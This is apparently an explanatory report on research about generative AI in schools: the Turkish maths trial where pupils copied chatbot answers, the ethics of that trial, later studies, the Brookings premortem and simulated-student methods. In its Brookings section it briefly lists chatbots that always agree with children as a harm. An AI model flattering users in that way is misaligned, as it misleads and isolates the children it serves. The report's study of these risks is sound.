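After each exam the researchers asked pupils how it had gone. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or performed worse than the others, and those who had used the hint-giving tutor overestimated how well they had done. The researchers also asked how much exam time pupils would trade for AI help. Compared with pupils who had no AI, the plain-chatbot group offered about two minutes more and the tutor group nearly four minutes more. A satisfaction survey at this school would have produced favourable results for both tools, much as the publishers' survey of Korean teachers did for the AI textbooks.

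Coursework would also have misled the school. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but in the exam the gap was as wide as in the classes without AI.

### Copied answers

Bastani and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why the plain chatbot did harm, that it taught pupils wrong maths and that it let them skip the thinking.

The researchers measured the plain chatbot's errors by typing "What is the answer?" into it ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Pupils did not do especially badly on exam questions whose practice counterparts the chatbot tended to solve by a wrong method, as they should have if those methods had misled them. They did slightly worse where it tended to make arithmetic errors, but the statistical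 evidence for this is weak.

The practice scores suggest that pupils were copying from the chatbot. They lost about as many marks when it made an arithmetic slip as when it used a wrong method. Fifteen-year-olds can usually spot bad arithmetic if they read it, so many of them probably weren't reading the chatbot's solutions.

The chat records fit this explanation. In the last of the four sessions, 36% of the opening messages to the plain chatbot asked for the answer and another 26% just repeated the question. By then, the most common opening message to the hint-giving tutor was an attempted answer, followed by a request for help. Pupils with this tutor also spent about two minutes longer using it in each session.

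One pair of questions from the tenth-grade material shows what pupils lose by copying answers. In the practice session, they had to work out how many ways twelve people can form three teams of four, which is 5,775. In the exam, they had to do the same for fifteen people forming three teams of five, named A, B and C. Naming the teams multiplies the count by six, because swapping two teams now makes a different arrangement. Pupils who had worked through the practice problem would have seen the division by six and might have asked whether it still applied. Copying 5,775 would have given them no method to adapt.

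The evidence for this mechanism is good but indirect, because nobody assigned pupils to copy or not to copy. The hint-giving tutor also differed from the plain chatbot in two ways: it had the correct solutions, and it withheld them. The trial can't show which of these protected the pupils.

### Was it right to run it?

In autumn 2023, GPT-4 had been public for about six months. Alp Sungu, one of the lead researchers, said in an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that there was "remarkably little causal evidence" about AI in education at the time. Sungu had not expected the result: "you generally don't run a study expecting the treatment to hurt outcomes."

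Sungu's surprise does not settle whether there was equipoise, which depends on disagreement among experts, but there was such disagreement. The researchers themselves saw the danger, or they would not have built a version that refused to give answers. They also cited an American aviation regulator's advice that pilots should fly by hand more often to keep up their skills. On the other hand, many studies had found that tutoring helps pupils, and there was hope that a chatbot could act as a tutor. The case for equipoise is strong for the hint-giving tutor and weaker for the plain chatbot, since few teachers would have expected a machine that hands out answers to help pupils learn. Still, informed people could reasonably have thought that explanations on demand would beat a textbook, and some later trials with college students have found that they do.

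The team could have reduced the risk before the first lesson by testing the chatbot without involving pupils. Asking it for 570 answers would have shown that it was wrong about half the time. The Belmont Report told committees to ask whether a study needs human subjects, so anyone following it would want that check done first. But the check would have led the team to fix the wrong fault. They would naturally have responded to a 51% success rate by supplying correct solutions, and pupils can copy from a chatbot that gives correct solutions at least as easily. A current model would get nearly all these problems right and pass the check without any repair.

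The protocol in the working paper covers the laptops, log-ins, graders and spare batteries, but does not mention an ethics committee, parents' permission or pupils' assent. This does not prove that the team skipped these steps. A committee presumably approved the study, because *PNAS* requires authors to name the committee that approved any study on people. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gives the name of its review board and the protocol number on the first page. The working paper lists funding only from the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, so the US federal rules on ethics review may not have applied, although American universities commonly review such work anyway.

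Permission matters here because refusing would have been awkward. The researchers assigned whole classes, the sessions were ordinary lessons, and the work counted towards grades. They also kept every message the pupils typed. A pupil in a class given the plain chatbot could perhaps have left the laptop shut, but would then have gone without its help on marked work.

Nobody knows how long the harm lasted, because each exam came straight after the practice and the researchers gave no delayed test. Each practice period lasted at most 40 minutes, so a pupil spent less than three hours with the chatbot over the semester, revising topics that the class had already covered. Many pupils probably caught up before their next ordinary exam. A test a month after the last session would have shown whether they did, and it would have cost very little.

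The loss of learning was unfair, and so was the grading. Practice marks counted, so the AI groups received credit for work the AI had done. If practice and exam carried equal weight, a typical pupil would have averaged about 30 with no AI, 34 with the plain chatbot and 48 with the hint-giving tutor. Pupils whose learning suffered may have received better grades than classmates who learned more on their own. The school could have avoided this by grading only the exam, or by marking each pupil only against others in the same group.

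The school owed the plain-chatbot classes two fairly modest things, an honest account of the result and another lesson on the topics they had practised. The protocol mentions neither. Stopping the trial early was never a realistic protection, because the loss was only about two and a half times its standard error even after all four sessions, and halfway through it would have looked like noise.

Anyone could open ChatGPT at home without joining a trial, and teenagers went on to use such tools for homework in large numbers. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported on a working paper by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, who tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. The paper found that generative AI raised their homework scores by 18%, cut the time they spent on assignments by about a third, and lowered their closed-book exam scores by 20%. Nobody assigned these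 pupils to use AI, so it is harder to be sure of the cause than in Turkey, but the pattern is similar.

The same shift in study habits appears in American data. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent learning the word problems fell by 31.3%. It fell by 9% among middle-schoolers and did not detectably change among fifth-graders.

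Compared with this, giving 242 pupils a plain chatbot for under three hours each was a small harm to accept for an early warning, so the trial was justified. Its faults were the grading and the lack of a follow-up test, both of which the team could have fixed without weakening the experiment.

### What later studies have found

When the Turkish result came out, there were almost no studies to compare it with, and there are still few. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review by Stanford University researchers published in March, searched 818 papers on AI in education and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the student studies among those 20 took place in an American school.

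By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) had updated the count to 52, adding the 32 studies that met the standard among 868 new papers. Five of the new studies of students took place in US schools. Most of the others involved university students, and science and computing were the most common subjects. The researchers still found no evidence on whether AI produces lasting learning gains. The persistent gains they describe were measured at most about a week after the lesson.

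Students who have AI produce their work tend to do worse later without it. Walker and colleagues cite a study in which Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. When students instead use AI to explain material or guide their practice, some studies find gains and others find none.

The Turkish researchers had found that AI harmed learning, but Contractor and Reyes found a benefit. They had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. The students with AI scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among those who had used AI to explain things and faded among those who had let it write for them. But the students chose how to use the tool, so those who asked for explanations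 may already have been more interested in learning.

The two trials differed in students' age, subject and task, and any of these differences might explain the opposite results. Undergraduates studying an unfamiliar topic for no grade may have had less reason to copy than schoolchildren working on marked maths problems.

In an experiment that Walker and colleagues include, 199 American college students worked with GPT-5. Those who got the answer and an explanation at once did better on a later test than those who were first given encouragement and hints. This casts doubt on the design lesson from the Turkish trial that a tutor should withhold answers. Perhaps the teachers' notes in the Turkish tutor mattered more than its refusal to give answers.

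Bastani has since tried another approach in a five-month Python course for 770 Taiwanese high-school students. Every student had the same AI tutor, and an algorithm chose the order of the problems for half of them. According to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, the students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher on the exam. This is a useful gain, but because both groups had the AI tutor, the study doesn't show whether the tutor was better than no tutor.

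Other recent results are more favourable to AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports good results from a British trial in which human tutors supervised the chatbot. A Nigerian trial also had good results, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports another in higher education. These results do not overturn the Turkish finding, which concerned a plain chatbot that pupils could use as they liked.

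### When teachers use the AI

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a later paper by Sungu and different colleagues, Lira and Duckworth, found harm from giving AI to teachers. The trial, described in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private Turkish schools for ten weeks in spring 2025. Randomly selected teachers got an assistant based on ChatGPT and adapted to the national curriculum. They used it mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

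Pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 SD. They found their classes less enjoyable, interesting and important, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores did not change, and Walker and colleagues describe the loss of confidence across all pupils as marginal. But both achievement and confidence fell among pupils of teachers whose classes had already been doing less well.

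The effect on motivation is modest. The researchers did not watch lessons or analyse the materials, so they can only guess at the cause. Sungu suspects that generated material is competent but uniform, and that weaker teachers use it without revising it. Teachers without the assistant could use other AI tools, which may have hidden part of the harm.

A school assessing this assistant in advance would have looked for factual errors and leaks of pupils' data, and checked whether the lesson plans were any good. In an earlier English trial, AI shortened teachers' preparation time, and the researchers detected no drop in the quality of lesson plans. A school relying on that evidence would have approved the assistant, and would have had no particular reason to ask pupils whether they still found the subject interesting.

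This kind of trial also complicates consent. The pupils never used the tool, so a committee might count only the teachers as subjects, even though the pupils were affected.

### The case for comparing real students

Both Turkish trials support the argument that some harms appear only when researchers compare real students who have the tool with similar students who don't, because the tool can look good by every measure a school normally sees. In the maths trial, practice marks rose, weaker pupils seemed to catch up and nobody felt they were learning less. Closely watching only the pupils with AI would not have revealed the harm, since a pupil who scores 27 in an exam looks like any other pupil who finds maths hard. The loss is visible only in comparison with the classes without AI, which scored 32.

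The mechanism of the harm was predictable. Teachers have always known that copying answers teaches very little, and anybody could have checked whether the plain chatbot gave answers away. But that wasn't enough to predict the net effect, which depends on how many pupils copy and how much the others gain from explanations. Reasoning from copying alone would also have predicted a loss for the American undergraduates, but they gained.

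The better objection is that researchers can study real learners without using a compulsory class. One of the American studies in the Stanford review recruited 58 high-school students through a research company, who could refuse without a teacher noticing. It is reasonable to try a new tool on volunteers first, but they are likely to be keener than a whole class and less tempted to copy, so a tool that helps them could still harm a reluctant ninth-grader. When the trial moves into ordinary lessons, practice marks should not count towards grades, and researchers should test the pupils again, without the AI, some weeks later.

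## The Brookings premortem: asking what could go wrong

The researchers in Turkey gave a plain chatbot to 242 pupils and found that it set them back. In a premortem, people look for harm without involving pupils, by imagining that a plan has already failed and listing the reasons. The most ambitious premortem for schools is Brookings' *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026), which researchers at the Washington think tank worked on for a year. They concluded that the risks of generative AI to students currently overshadow the benefits.

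### Klein's method

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the method for readers of the *Harvard Business Review*. Many projects fail, he argued, because people who see the weaknesses keep quiet during planning. An ordinary review asks what might go wrong, and a doubter can let the question pass. Klein's exercise takes the failure as given, so anyone who names a weakness is helping to explain it and doesn't seem to be attacking the plan. It has five steps:

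1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially the impolitic ones.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
5. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

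One of Klein's examples is a project to give military planners advanced algorithms for air campaigns. In the premortem, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops used in the field. The developers already had a fast shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. A premortem can bring out knowledge that people have kept to themselves, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody present has.

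The English school with eight year-9 classes could run a premortem before signing anything. The head would ask the maths teachers, a technician, a parent and a few older pupils to imagine that it is July and the school has dropped the AI tutor, and to write down why. Somebody might write that pupils pasted in the questions and copied the answers. Staff can check in ten minutes whether the tutor allows this. Another reason might be that the vendor changed the software in March, which the school can address in the contract. If somebody writes that pupils lost interest in maths, the school will know to measure that, but the group can't tell how likely it is.

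### What the 30% measured

Klein cited one study to support the method, writing that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had found in 1989 that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, who went back to the study in *The premortem*, reports only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

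A group that would have listed ten reasons therefore lists about thirteen. The extra three might include the one that matters, or they might repeat a concern already on the list, such as teachers disliking the tool. The study doesn't support Klein's word "correctly", so quoting the 30% as a gain in accuracy repeats his mistake.

Klein later tested the method with two colleagues in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), which measured how sure people were that a plan would work. By Collins's account, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu, each using one of five methods. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

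This is useful to know about people who are too attached to a project, as the officials behind South Korea's AI textbooks probably were. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan deserves less of it, and a good plan would presumably have lost support in the same way.

The best evidence Collins describes is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Senior faculty members then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and did better at spotting the rare, serious ones that the planners of the real project had missed.

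That supports Klein, though it comes from only about twenty teams and a single engineering scenario. The participants were also experts in the kind of project they were assessing, whereas few people yet have comparable experience of how a conversational tutor affects a class over a year.

### How Brookings ran its premortem

The Center for Universal Education at Brookings set up a task force in September 2024, with members from governments, teacher organisations, companies and family networks. Brookings' *The world needs a 'premortem' on generative AI* (2024) used smartphones as a warning. Many teachers and parents had welcomed phones as a cheap way to get information, and the problems with attention and mental health became clear only later. Punya Mishra, a member of the task force, writes in *An AI Premortem* (2026) that he once made the same mistake with social media. He concentrated on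 how to use it in class and did not think about polarisation or children's mental health.

In Brookings' version of the exercise, a team imagines that it is 2035 and its innovation has failed, groups the possible causes, and works back to what people could do now. The premortems began in December 2024, and from January 2025 the researchers also collected evidence in more conventional ways. A slide presentation by Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, who wrote the report, lists 226 interviews with students, parents and educators, 71 experts in focus groups and 232 people consulted. These add up to more than the study's total of 505 people in 50 countries, perhaps because some took part in more than one way. The researchers also reviewed over 400 studies and convened a Delphi panel of 21 education leaders and AI specialists. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions in rounds and can revise their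 views after seeing what the others think.

The study sorted the possible harms into six groups:

- **Cognitive development.** Students hand their thinking to the software and lose knowledge, reading and writing skills, and critical thinking.
- **Social and emotional development.** Chatbots that always agree can take the place of friends who don't.
- **Trust.** Teachers doubt that students wrote their work, and students doubt that teachers wrote the feedback.
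- **Safety.** Companies collect children's data, and children meet sexualised content, bias and surveillance.
- **Dependence.** Students come to feel that they can't work without AI.
- **Inequality.** Richer schools buy better tools. Rebecca Winthrop, one of the authors, told NPR in a story that GBH also carried that schools would, for the first time, have to pay more for more accurate information.

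The six benefits are wider access to education, time saved for teachers, better learning outcomes, personalised teaching, help for students with disabilities, and better assessment. A programme for Afghan girls, whom the Taliban bar from school after the primary years, has used AI to turn the national curriculum into lessons on WhatsApp.

Some of the listed harms are specific enough to test for without involving children. To illustrate bias, Burns and colleagues show two prompts that ask for feedback on an essay by a seventh-grader, who is described as liking rap in one and classical music in the other. Any school can run both prompts on a tool it is considering and compare the replies.

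The twelve recommendations range from redesigning schooling to helping families manage AI at home. The most relevant to adoption are that schools buy technology that protects privacy and safety, use AI tools that "teach, not tell", and involve teachers, students and parents in designing them. Brookings also wants governments to regulate educational AI and researchers to study how children learn with it. It asks everyone concerned to advance at least one recommendation over the next three years.

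### What the verdict rests on

Brookings reached its verdict by comparing the kinds of benefit and risk involved, without estimating the size of either. Its main reason is that the risks undermine children's basic development and so may prevent the benefits altogether. In the official summary's example, even good AI materials lose much of their value if students stop trusting their teachers. This is a serious argument, and it resembles what happened in Turkey, where higher practice scores did not help pupils who had skipped the thinking. But the argument depends on how often the harm occurs and how severe it is, and a harm to something basic can still be small or rare.

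Counts of what participants said cannot supply those numbers. *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* (fitzyhistory, 2026), a partly admiring newsletter post, gives figures from a chart in the report. Harm to thinking made up 65% of the risks named by students, 46% of those named by parents, 44% by teachers and 18% by experts. Safety made up 27% of the risks named by experts, 6% by teachers and 3% by parents.

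According to the post, the 65% suggests that students know what AI does to their learning and that the problem is bigger than adults realise. The first claim is plausible, since students see themselves copying. The second doesn't follow, because a share of mentions shows only how readily a worry comes to mind. Parents seldom named safety, yet one leak could expose the records of every child in a district. The chart's groups are also small, with 68 students and 41 parents from a study that covered 50 countries.

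The verdict also covers very different uses of AI. Burns and colleagues observe that the benefits appear to come from "narrow" uses and the risks from "wide" ones. According to the summary, tools designed for children, with accurate content and safeguards, enrich learning, while general-purpose tools with few protections tend to diminish it. A member of the steering committee said, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are." Much of the harm that Brookings describes therefore happens at home, with general chatbots that no school has approved.

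A school board shouldn't treat "the risks overshadow the benefits" as a finding about the particular AI tutor it is considering. A narrow maths tutor might be much better than the average use of AI, and rejecting it wouldn't stop students from using chatbots at home. The list of harms is more useful to the board, which can ask the vendor about each one.

### Foresight or hindsight

Klein's exercise takes place before a project begins, but ChatGPT had been public for two years by the time Brookings started. In one of the surveys that Burns and colleagues collected, 91% of American 13- to 17-year-olds had used generative AI in their personal lives. Brookings refers to damage that AI has already caused, and NPR called the risks "already abundant and obvious".

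The exercise was therefore only partly foresight. The questions about 2035 concerned the future, but the students, parents and teachers were largely describing what they had seen, and the literature review covered existing research. This makes the list of harms more believable. It also makes the exercise weaker evidence that people can find such harms through imagination alone, because children had already used the tools, without any ethics review.

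No one in the Brookings exercise had the role of Klein's project manager, who can change the plan the next morning. Companies, ministries and families all shape generative AI in education, and they were not going to rewrite a common plan together. This probably explains why so many of the recommendations are broad. A district with one contract to sign is much closer to the situation Klein had in mind.

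### The critics

William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed the report for the National Education Policy Center, which publishes expert reviews of think-tank research. Penuel (2026) objects in *NEPC Review* that the report does not systematically weigh its evidence. According to the center's summary of the review, Penuel considers the report useful for anticipating harms and benefits but not a clear blueprint for changing course. The summary warns that readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same material.

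The first objection is more damaging. The Stanford review, published two months later, found very few papers with strong causal evidence. Unless the 400 studies Brookings chose were unusually strong, most of them could not show that AI caused the effects they reported. A randomised trial and a survey of worried teachers are both worth reading, but anyone who bases a verdict on both needs to explain how much weight each received. Brookings concedes that rigorous long-term evidence is scarce and that nobody, including AI's developers, can fully predict the effects. It presents the report as the start of a conversation, and its verdict would have been easier to defend if it had been worded as tentatively.

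Penuel also complained that the report left unclear who should carry out its recommendations. A separate Brookings brief, dated March 2026, marks who should lead and who should support each one. But for the first recommendation, on changing what students do in school, it lists eight kinds of actor as having a role, including governments, funders, families and students. A school leader is unlikely to learn what to do from that list.

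fitzyhistory makes a similar complaint from closer to the classroom. Asking each group to take up one recommendation in three years seems feeble to the author, given how grave the report's opening is. The post also picks up a tension in the argument. Brookings blames much of the harm on placing new technology on top of schools that have hardly changed since the nineteenth century, but says AI should not drive the reform of those schools. The post asks what else will, when decades of calls for reform have failed.

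That is fair criticism of the recommendation on remaking schooling. It applies less to the recommendations on buying safe products and regulating them, which a government could follow without reforming schools.

### Going slow to go fast

Winthrop (2026) has since applied the verdict to the pace of adoption in *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach*, published in September, which argues for basing the approach to AI in schools on evidence from the field. South Korea's untested rollout shows what can happen when a system adopts AI without that evidence.

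Gathering evidence about AI tools in schools requires students to use them. A school system can go slowly by letting a few classes use a tool and comparing them with others, or by letting nobody use it and waiting for evidence from elsewhere. If every system waits, no such evidence will arrive. New York City paused AI in its elementary and middle schools for a year (Gioino, 2026, *Mamdani to New York City kids*). Reich (2026) replied in *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* that the city's new rules left too little room for rigorous experimentation by teachers and students.

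The two positions are compatible if schools limit how many pupils use AI at first without slowing the research. The research is urgent because students are already using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school, and concludes that schools are adopting the tools faster than researchers can evaluate them.

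### The argument for foresight, and the Collingridge dilemma

A premortem is a good first step because asking people to imagine a failure exposes no child to a new risk and costs very little. Even the Brookings study, with its hundreds of interviews, cost far less than South Korea's government spent on its textbooks, and a school needs only a room and an hour or two to run its own premortem. The school doesn't have to settle questions of consent or equipoise first. A premortem can also find faults that would make a trial pointless, such as a tool that pupils can't log in to.

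One drawback of the premortem is that participants give only reasons why the plan failed, which by design lowers their confidence in it. Nobody has to imagine that the school rejected the tool and a struggling pupil went without help. A school should therefore run the exercise a second time on the decision not to adopt the tool.

The more fundamental objection is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive.

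Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma appear in Brookings' commentary. In the 2024 call for a premortem, its researchers acknowledged that some effects of a technology "take years to manifest". They mentioned Thomas Edison, who predicted that electricity would free women from housework but did not foresee new chores such as vacuuming. Brookings' *AI’s future for students is in our hands* makes the other point, that uses of AI in education are not yet entrenched, so there is still time to influence them. If Collingridge was right, a panel's predictions are least reliable during that time.

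The dilemma is a strong argument against letting a premortem replace a trial, but it is a weak reason to skip the premortem, because people can see some harms earlier than others. Experienced teachers can predict wrong answers, data leaks and copied homework, which show up in the first week. It is much harder to foresee how five years with a chatbot will affect a child's patience or friendships, and a panel of 21 experts has hardly more evidence about that than a sensible parent.

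Collingridge concluded that people should prefer choices they can easily reverse once they learn more. For a school, that means a short contract, data it can delete, and teachers who can still teach the topic without the software. South Korea's ministry did the opposite when it told publishers that every school would have to adopt the books. Because foresight is limited, Van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment that proceeds in small steps under ethical conditions.

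A premortem can still improve the trial that follows it. The Brookings list of harms includes disengagement, under cognitive development, and the second Turkish trial measured a fall in pupils' motivation. Nobody could have worked out from the list how large that fall would be, or that it would come from AI that only the teachers used. But a team that had read the list would have known to ask pupils, both before and after the trial, whether they enjoyed the subject.

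## Simulated students: testing without children

A premortem can identify only the problems its participants are able to imagine. Some researchers now use a simulated student instead, which is a large language model instructed to behave and develop like a student with a given profile. The simulated student uses the tool while the researchers record what it does and how it changes. If it responded as a real pupil would, a school could discover a harm before any child used the tool.

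### The Tsinghua proposal

In *Student Development Agent*, Jiang and Zhang (2025), two education researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that because education can change a student irreversibly, every AI tool for learning needs rigorous controlled trials before wide adoption. But they add that long, large trials are not always feasible, and that an untested system puts students at risk even in an experiment. They therefore propose doing the earliest testing on simulated students, an approach they call "risk-free" in their subtitle.

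Four kinds of information go into a simulated student:

- the learning environment, such as the subject, the teaching method and the technology
- features that stay fixed, such as age, family income, first language or a disability
- features that schooling may change, such as knowledge, motivation and confidence
- the actions open to the student, such as asking a question in class or filling in a questionnaire

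Jiang and Zhang found the headings for the first three by collecting 343,238 research articles on education, having GPT-4o sort the keywords from the abstracts, and asking two experts to check the groups. Their design also gives the model findings from published studies of similar students and settings, and a record of what the simulated student has done so far.

They summarise the simulation in one formula:

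{Dₜ₊₁, Bₜ₊₁} = F(D₀…ₜ, B₀…ₜ, E, W, A)

D stands for the student's features that can change, B for behaviour, E for the environment, W for the fixed features and A for the possible actions. The small letters number the time periods, such as lessons or weeks. The student's next state and behaviour depend on all earlier states and behaviour, the environment, the student's background and what the student is able to do.

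F is a language model that runs twice in each period. The first run generates what the student does next, and the second uses that behaviour to estimate how the student has changed. Suppose a simulated 15-year-old starts with a motivation score of 60 out of 100 and meets a tutor that gives students the answers. The model might generate that she asks for the answer and moves on, then lower her motivation to 57, which becomes her starting score for the next lesson.

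This loop lets the simulation cover a whole term, but it also carries mistakes forward. If the true figure after the first lesson was 52, every later lesson starts from the wrong number. No real student corrects the model, so the 57 is only its estimate of how such a girl would feel.

### One module and five traits

Jiang and Zhang tested the idea on an online course about artificial general intelligence, in which AI characters play the teacher and some of the classmates. In June 2024, 110 real students took the course and answered questionnaires before and after it. The researchers picked 42 of them to cover a wide range of attitudes, behaviour and test scores, and used each student's answers from before the course to build a simulated counterpart.

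Each simulated student worked through the first module in a web browser. It saw the slides and the teacher's script, and could post a message or type "continue". At the end it rated its motivation, academic confidence, grit, self-regulation and acceptance of the technology, each from 0 to 100. Jiang and Zhang compared these ratings with the answers of the 42 real students.

The table shows the typical error in points, measured as root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. The simple average assigns every student the group's mean score from before the course. The regression is a statistical formula fitted to the real students' later answers, which would not be available when making a forecast.

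| Trait | Simple average | Simulated student | Regression on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 11.18 | 9.31 | 5.93 |
| Academic confidence | 14.72 | 9.54 | 7.54 |
| Grit | 13.30 | 10.74 | 7.85 |
| Self-regulation | 8.92 | 8.47 | 5.37 |
| Acceptance of technology | 9.82 | 8.53 | 6.01 |

The simulated students beat the simple average on all five traits on this measure, though barely on self-regulation. On mean absolute error, which treats every point of error alike, the simple average had the lower error for self-regulation, 6.24 against 6.59. Jiang and Zhang nevertheless write that their approach did better on every trait and both measures. A second version, in which the simulated students filled in the full questionnaires, worked better for acceptance of technology, but its error on motivation was 17.41, far higher than the simple average's.

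The comparison also favours the simulation because each simulated student was given its counterpart's scores from before the course, while the simple average did not take individual scores into account. Suppose two students start at 40 and 80 and do not change. The average predicts 60 for both and misses each by 20 points, while a model that repeats the starting scores is exactly right, even though it has not forecast anything. A fair baseline would have predicted that each student's score stays the same, but Jiang and Zhang do not report one.

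A school choosing a tool needs to know the average change more than any one pupil's score. On four of the five traits, the simulated students' scores differed significantly from the real ones even on average. The changes that matter can also be small, like the fall in motivation of 0.11 standard deviations in the second Turkish trial. In the Tsinghua test, predicting the same motivation score for every student gave an error of 11.18, so the standard deviation of the real scores was at most 11.18. A fall of 0.11 standard deviations would therefore be at most about 1.2 points, while the simulation typically missed a student's motivation score by 9.

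Jiang and Zhang left several parts of the proposal untested. They did not try to predict learning, although lost learning was the harm in the Turkish maths trial. They had no comparison group of real students who did not take the course, so even a perfect forecast of later scores would not have shown the course's effect. The instructions they published for the model include nothing about family background or disability, and no findings from earlier research. Their test gives some reason to pursue the idea further, but no reason to rely on it for a decision about a school.

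### Making a student's mistakes

The test covered what the simulated students reported about themselves. For a tutor, it matters more whether they get stuck where pupils do. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked this against about 1,900 online conversations in which trained human tutors helped middle-school pupils with a maths problem. At each point in a conversation, a model wrote the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the pupil had really written on seven measures, including whether the answer was right, whether it contained the same mistake and how close the wording was.

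Researchers tried two ways of simulating students. One was to instruct a strong general model, usually GPT-4.1, to act like a pupil, sometimes adding a personality profile or a sample conversation. The other was to train much smaller models on real pupils' messages.

Instructing a model to act as a pupil, without training it to do so, worked badly. When the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same one about 2% of the time, compared with 8% for the best trained model. Even when GPT-4.1 received a summary of the conversation it was meant to reproduce, it matched only 19% of the mistakes.

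The trained models came closer to real pupils on most other measures, such as wording and the kind of message sent. Real pupils wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote nearly eleven after seeing a sample conversation. When one tutor invited a pupil to enter an answer, the real pupil wrote "yes" and the simulated pupil wrote a full, punctuated sentence of thanks.

These scores could never reach 100%, because nobody can fully predict what a 12-year-old will type next. Scarlatos and colleagues also had only one conversation for each pupil, and a longer record might have helped. But the instructed models erred consistently in one direction, asking for information more often than real pupils did and giving more right answers. A class of these simulated pupils would be more eager and more able than a real one, and would probably copy fewer answers than the pupils in Turkey did.

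Developers train language models to be capable at everything, which makes it hard for researchers to get them to be partly ignorant in a consistent way. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox." Teachers who had tutored simulated students noticed the effects, according to *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a paper on imitating students with ADHD. They complained that the simulated students all used complex language and lacked emotional responses.

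Simulated students are more accurate when trained on individual students' records. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois built a separate small model for each of 60 learners of chess, English writing or maths. The chess models predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, against 23% for GPT-5.4 with instructions and examples of the player's games. The gain in maths was small, from 61% to 64% of a student's chosen answers predicted correctly.

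Yang and colleagues also measured how well the models respond to teaching, and in maths theirs moved to the correct answer after 92% of a tutor's explanations. The measure counts reaching the right answer as success, whatever the real student would have done, so a simulated student that learned from every explanation would get a perfect score and make any tutor tested on it look excellent. The measure suits the researchers' purpose, which was to produce a signal for training tutors. Competitive chess players rated the tutor trained this way above two alternatives, but nobody measured whether it improved anyone's chess.

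### Predicting what a tool changes

A simulated student could imitate pupils well and still be wrong about a new tool's effect, because that effect is the difference between how pupils do with the tool and how they would have done without it. The clearest evidence comes from outside education. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (December 2026), Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues simulated the participants in two completed trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana.

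In the Swedish data the researchers had set aside for checking, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and minus 5 points. The researchers then trained the models on a pilot sample of a fifth of the real participants, and the simulated vaccination rates came close to the true ones. But the predicted effects mostly reflected chance variation in the pilot, and they were no more accurate than guessing that the payment and the other measures had no effect.

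Without any extra training, GPT-4o estimated the payment's effect at 4.2 points, which matches the published result. That result may have been in its training data, since OpenAI trained the model after the trial was published. A new classroom tool would have no published results, so this match may not show how well GPT-4o could predict that tool's effects.

A term with a maths tutor involves hundreds of small decisions by a child, whereas vaccination is a single decision by an adult. The term seems likely to be harder to simulate, though it could conceivably be easier, since models have been trained on a great deal of maths. Batistoni and colleagues draw a rule from their result that also applies to schools. Anyone who uses simulated people to forecast an effect should test how well they predict that effect, because a close resemblance to real people proves little about the forecast.

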